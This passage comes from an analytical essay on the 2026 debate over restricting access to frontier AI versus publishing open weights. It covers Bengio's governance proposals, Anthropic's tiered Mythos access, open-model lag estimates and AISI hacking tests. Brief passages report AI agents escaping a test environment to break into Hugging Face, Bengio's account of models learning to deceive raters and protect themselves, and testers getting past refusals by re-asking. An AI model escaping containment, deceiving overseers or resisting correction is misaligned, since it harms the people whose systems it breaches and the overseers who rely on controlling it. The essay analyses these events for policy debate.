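- **Controlled access.** Trustworthy researchers could examine the code under technical controls that stop them from taking a copy away. Outsiders would then not have to rely on the company's own account of its system.

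The *Journal of Democracy* article of 2023 is more ambitious. Bengio expects that even good regulation will miss some rogue AIs, so he wants a "Plan B", a network of laboratories that would develop safe AI to defend humanity against them. The network has several rules to prevent the laboratories or their sponsors from abusing this AI:

| Rule | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Laboratories in several democracies share their advances with each other | One country gets far ahead of the rest and then stops being a democracy |
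| The laboratories are non-profits | Investors push for market dominance at the expense of safety |
| Governments provide most of the money but do not run the laboratories | A government uses the AI against its opponents |
| The member countries negotiate the funding together and ban any use of the AI for military or economic dominance | A sponsor attaches its own conditions, or the members start an arms race |
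| An umbrella organisation sets common standards and has a link to a body such as the United Nations | A few rich countries keep the power for themselves |

Bengio also thinks that concentrated power makes catastrophic mistakes more likely. He argues that dictators tend to act too confidently on one interpretation of events, while democracies weigh several. If he is right, shared governance would reduce the risk of losing control of AI as well as the risk of abuse.

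By 2026 Bengio wanted governments to have a larger role in decisions about AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview he proposed that a coalition of countries fund the most advanced AI, perhaps together with companies, with the coalition making the final decisions. Its members would sign a treaty with a way to verify compliance, so it could work even if they did not trust each other. They would promise to develop AI safely, never use it to dominate others, and share the benefits.

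### Would shared control work?

Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments might work together to oppress the rest of the world, that one of them might seize control later, or that their leaders might turn the AI on their own citizens. He pointed out that a company at least has no army. Bengio replied that the treaty would have to be clear about the coalition's mission, and that the coalition should start with democracies and eventually include the whole world. He admitted he could not guarantee success, but argued that if ten governments had to decide together, the group could withstand one "bad apple".

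To use invented numbers, if each of ten governments had an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse the AI, and abuse required six of them to agree, the risk of abuse would be about 0.015%, compared with 10% if a single government held the AI. But the chances are probably not independent, because democracies can decline at the same time and all ten members would share an interest in staying ahead of the countries outside. The calculation therefore does little to answer Wiblin's first objection.

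More laboratories also mean more places where an accident or theft could happen. If each of ten laboratories had a 1% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would lose control would be nearly 10%. Bengio answered in 2023 that the rogue AI would then face several good AIs at least as capable as itself. A year later, he rejected a similar argument from open-source advocates. He could reply that a few careful laboratories with prepared defences are safer than millions of private users. But if a new pathogen gives the attacker a decisive advantage, it isn't clear that the other nine laboratories could stop it.

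Bengio would also keep much of the network's research secret, so that nobody could design an attack to get past the defences. LeCun thinks secrecy does a lot of harm. He told Manyika that safety might justify publishing less, but that a hard scientific problem needs the ideas of the whole research community. He also values publication because critics can catch mistakes that researchers hide from themselves. The second point is probably more serious for Bengio, because the laboratories would be asking the world to trust AI whose safety most scientists could not check. The laboratories could check each other, but they would have the same sponsors and mission.

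### What would limits do without these institutions?

Limits on access make misuse by outsiders less likely but may make abuse by insiders more likely, so they are worth having only if they prevent more harm than they add. Boards, treaties and public scrutiny would help keep the added harm small. Without these safeguards, the limits might still be worth having, but the case for them would depend on how much one trusts the companies and governments that control the technology.

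The institutions Bengio proposed did not exist at the time, and most still don't. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he listed power concentration, misuse and loss of control as global threats. He asked for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, proof of safety that satisfies independent experts, and a shared system for reporting incidents. The next month, he and Hinton joined hundreds of scientists in calling for an international regulator, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

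The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany had awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero is an independent non-profit funded by two democracies, so it looks a lot like one laboratory in the network Bengio proposed in 2023. But Bengio had told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to set up their own standards body. If that is the only new institution to emerge, the leading companies will write the rules, which is what LeCun feared.

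One argument for limits anyway is that a government can lift a restriction later, while nobody can recall published weights. That advantage is real, but concentrated power may be just as hard to reverse. Bengio told Wiblin that a dictatorship with advanced AI would be much harder to remove than fascism or the Soviet system, because it could watch everyone, shape public opinion and find its opponents. A limit that covered only a few models and expired unless legislators renewed it would carry less of this risk.

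### The appeal to employees

In 2023 LeCun accused Bengio of inadvertently helping the leading AI companies. On 8 October 2026 Bengio addressed those companies' employees in an open letter for Transformer, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026). He asked them to consider whether they were helping to push humanity "towards the brink". He wrote that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had often spoken about the risk without doing enough about it. He also rejected the argument that each company has to win the race because it alone would use the technology morally.

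Bengio's letter asks researchers to leave these companies, which someone who wanted the companies to prosper would be unlikely to do. This makes the letter good evidence about his motives, though he also has an interest in recruitment, since he says that LawZero and similar groups need more people. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's objection, which was about the effect of Bengio's warnings. For example, the compulsory insurance that Bengio requested at the UN could favour companies that keep their model weights private, because an insurer would probably charge more to cover a model that anyone can download and modify than one whose developer can monitor how customers use it.

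Bengio also wrote that he did not expect governments to regulate sufficiently in time, even though the companies were asking for regulation. This is a problem for his plan, which relies on governments to put outsiders on company boards and to sign treaties. If governments act too late, the employees he was writing to may be among the few people left who can restrain the companies.

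## What restricted and open models show in 2026

By late 2026 some AI companies were restricting access to their strongest models, although the licences and treaties Bengio had asked for did not exist. Other developers were publishing the weights of models that were nearly as good. Both practices have now gone on long enough to check some of LeCun's and Bengio's predictions.

### Who gets Claude Mythos

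Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has weaker safeguards in those areas, and organisations that want it for security work or biomedical research have to apply to the company.

The split exists because a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to those who maintain the software and to those who want to attack it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most cyber work, but security teams that pass its checks can get one of three levels of access with less blocking. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders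 can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

This vetted access resembles what Bengio described to the Senate in 2023, when he compared access to powerful AI with permission to fly a passenger jet. But a public authority licenses pilots, whereas here the AI's developer decides who gets access, by criteria it can change. Bengio also wanted independent experts to check the most powerful systems. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, examine Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, although similar American organisations had access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which cites that report, adds that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

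The American government has also restricted access. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public model of this class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no way to check customers' nationality. IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that trusted American organisations got Mythos back first, and that the government dropped most of the restrictions after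 about three weeks, once Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access.

These events fit LeCun's warning only in part. He expected such control to come from rules against open models, but open models stayed legal. The public also got most of what the approved organisations had. Fable won't help with hacking, but that probably doesn't matter to someone who uses it to learn a language or follow the news, so the Mythos restrictions do little to narrow culture in the way LeCun fears. Anthropic's control over everything else about Fable is more relevant to that fear.

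The quick change of mind between spring and June could mean that the first warnings were exaggerated, as LeCun thinks they were for GPT-2, or that Anthropic built better safeguards in the meantime. The government evidently did not think the safeguards were good enough in June.

### How many months a restriction buys

Keeping one model from the public achieves less if people can download another that is just as capable. Several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar general estimate on its page *Open-weight models*.

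Two groups measured how far open-weight models trail frontier models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short security tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability.

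| What was measured | Open model | Lag | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Short security tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 months | AISI |
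| Simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |

The lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare for public ones, and their questions can end up in the training data. On another index, though, Kimi had almost caught up in October. It scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

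None of these figures covers models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka points out that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared the models by ability instead of time. It thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

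Mythos gives a rough idea of how long restricting a model can keep its level of skill from the public. Anthropic announced the first version in April and gave it only to selected organisations. If Lee and Barry are right, GLM-5.3 had matched the best closed models of March or April by mid-October at the latest, so the restriction delayed public access to that level of skill by about half a year.

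A half-year lead is useful if defenders can use it. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, in which companies with access to the restricted model can fix their software before attackers have a comparable tool. By the time an open model matches the old closed one, there is usually a new closed model that gives defenders another lead. But only defenders approved by the model's developer get this advantage, and it may not help much against biological weapons. If Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus would take years, a six-month lead would end long before the defence was ready.

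A longer delay would require several countries to act. If the United States banned the release of open weights, the best open model would still be Kimi, about three months behind. If China alone imposed the ban, the best one would be Ergo, and the lag would grow to about six months. Both countries would have to impose the ban to make the lag much longer, and a developer elsewhere might then take the lead in open models. This is a problem for anyone who wants to put Bengio's limits into national law, though he has asked for treaties from the start.

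### Has open release led to more harm?

AISI's result of 1 December 2026 shows why someone might want to withhold a model's weights. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

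The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. A customer using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a well-defended company would find it much harder. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the British cyber agency still took the result seriously enough to say that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

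Both models are closed, so the test is only indirect evidence about open weights. But it was run with the safeguards switched off, and users can do roughly the same to an open model. In July, AISI's testers got past refusals by the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro by asking again a few times, without removing its safeguards. If an open model matched GPT-6 Astra six or seven months after Astra went on the market, anyone could have these skills without safeguards by about May 2027. This estimate is rough because the next open model may not catch up as quickly as past ones did.

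Open models can already do damage of a more limited kind. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI had the open model GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes to the flaws. It built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to visit the attacker's website to have files stolen. This weakens one of the better arguments for the defence, that a single patch can protect millions of computers, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw before people install it.

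It is less clear how much harm people have done with open models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open release, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign that much had changed. A wave of reports of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive, hurried repair. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since someone with the Firefox exploit would still need to get people to visit the website.

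Lambert is right that the disaster some people predicted has not happened so far. Rob Wiblin, for example, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals. But GLM-5.3 arrived after selected defenders had spent months using Mythos to find and fix flaws, so its release doesn't show what would have happened if criminals had got Mythos in April, before those flaws were fixed. The wave of reports in October is also weak evidence for the other side, because many of the people who find and report flaws are defenders. All of this evidence concerns computer security, and there is no comparable test of how releasing a model publicly affects the risk from biological weapons, which Bengio and Amodei fear more.

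### Would limits on access have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, an episode the consultancy Booz Allen discusses in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Limits on public access would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own test. A developer of such agents would almost certainly have kept its access under any scheme Bengio proposed.

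In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of 11 September 2026, Bengio attributes such incidents to training, again tracing hidden goals to the way models learn to imitate people and then to please them. In the second stage, developers reward a model for correct answers, completed tasks and behaviour that human raters like. The model learns to look for whatever actions would have earned a reward, which may include flattering or deceiving the raters. It may also come to protect itself, like the robot in Russell's coffee example. More capable systems are better at finding such actions, and Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless companies change how they train models.

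Bengio calls these hypotheses, which experiments would need to confirm. If he is right, the remedies are a different training method and rules for developers. His 2023 proposals included some such rules, among them a ban on autonomous systems beyond GPT-4, and a licence could set conditions on how its holder trains and tests a model. Those parts of his plan might have prevented the July attack, but the limits on access, which LeCun objected to most, would not have.

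Access still has some effect on the risk of another incident. Open models trained the same way would presumably have the same tendencies, and many more people would run them, often with worse containment than OpenAI's.

### Do open weights spread power?

Only a few companies can pay for the computers behind the leading models. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. The computers are also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those shares are based on where the chips are and may differ from each country's share of use, because a foreign company can rent computers in an American data centre.

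A country that downloads Kimi gets none of this and still depends on Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes it, for the next model. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights in November.

Still, Moonshot's success suggests that a company can come close to the best models without being among the largest spenders, at least while it can learn from what the leaders have done. Willison lists Moonshot's K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $10 per million of output, a quarter of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. Competition at these prices limits what the leading companies can demand from their customers, even if it doesn't let those customers build a rival.

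The June export order showed another benefit of open models. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington, while a business running a downloaded model on its own computers would have been unaffected. Protection against losing a model this way is a large part of what LeCun wants. AISI worries about the misuse of open weights, but it also counts it as an advantage that the provider cannot change or withdraw a model somebody already has.

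### The two letters of July 2026

*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) describes two public letters from July 2026 that took up both sides of the dispute. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, released *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which called for wider adoption of models that institutions can download and modify. More than 270 had signed by 3 August. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* with support from two policy non-profits. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Their letter drew more than 1,300 signatures.

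It is unclear whether LeCun or Bengio signed either letter. The signatories of the first were companies and organisations, so LeCun could have signed it only through one, such as his startup. He would agree with the letter's request but perhaps not with its title, because he objects to American as well as Chinese dominance of AI. The second letter is close to Bengio's views on slowing down.

Scott complains that neither letter would take power from the companies. The first would spread their products further through the economy, and the second could make the few firms at the frontier indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Scott's criticism of the second letter is much like LeCun's of Bengio in 2023, but Scott is no friendlier to the open-weight companies.

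The two requests are compatible in principle, since a government could slow work on the most advanced models without restricting the release of weaker ones. This is harder in practice because, if only the leading closed labs slowed down, Kimi's developers could catch up in about three months, and defenders would lose the head start that vetted access gives them. A slowdown would have to include the companies that publish their weights, many of them Chinese.
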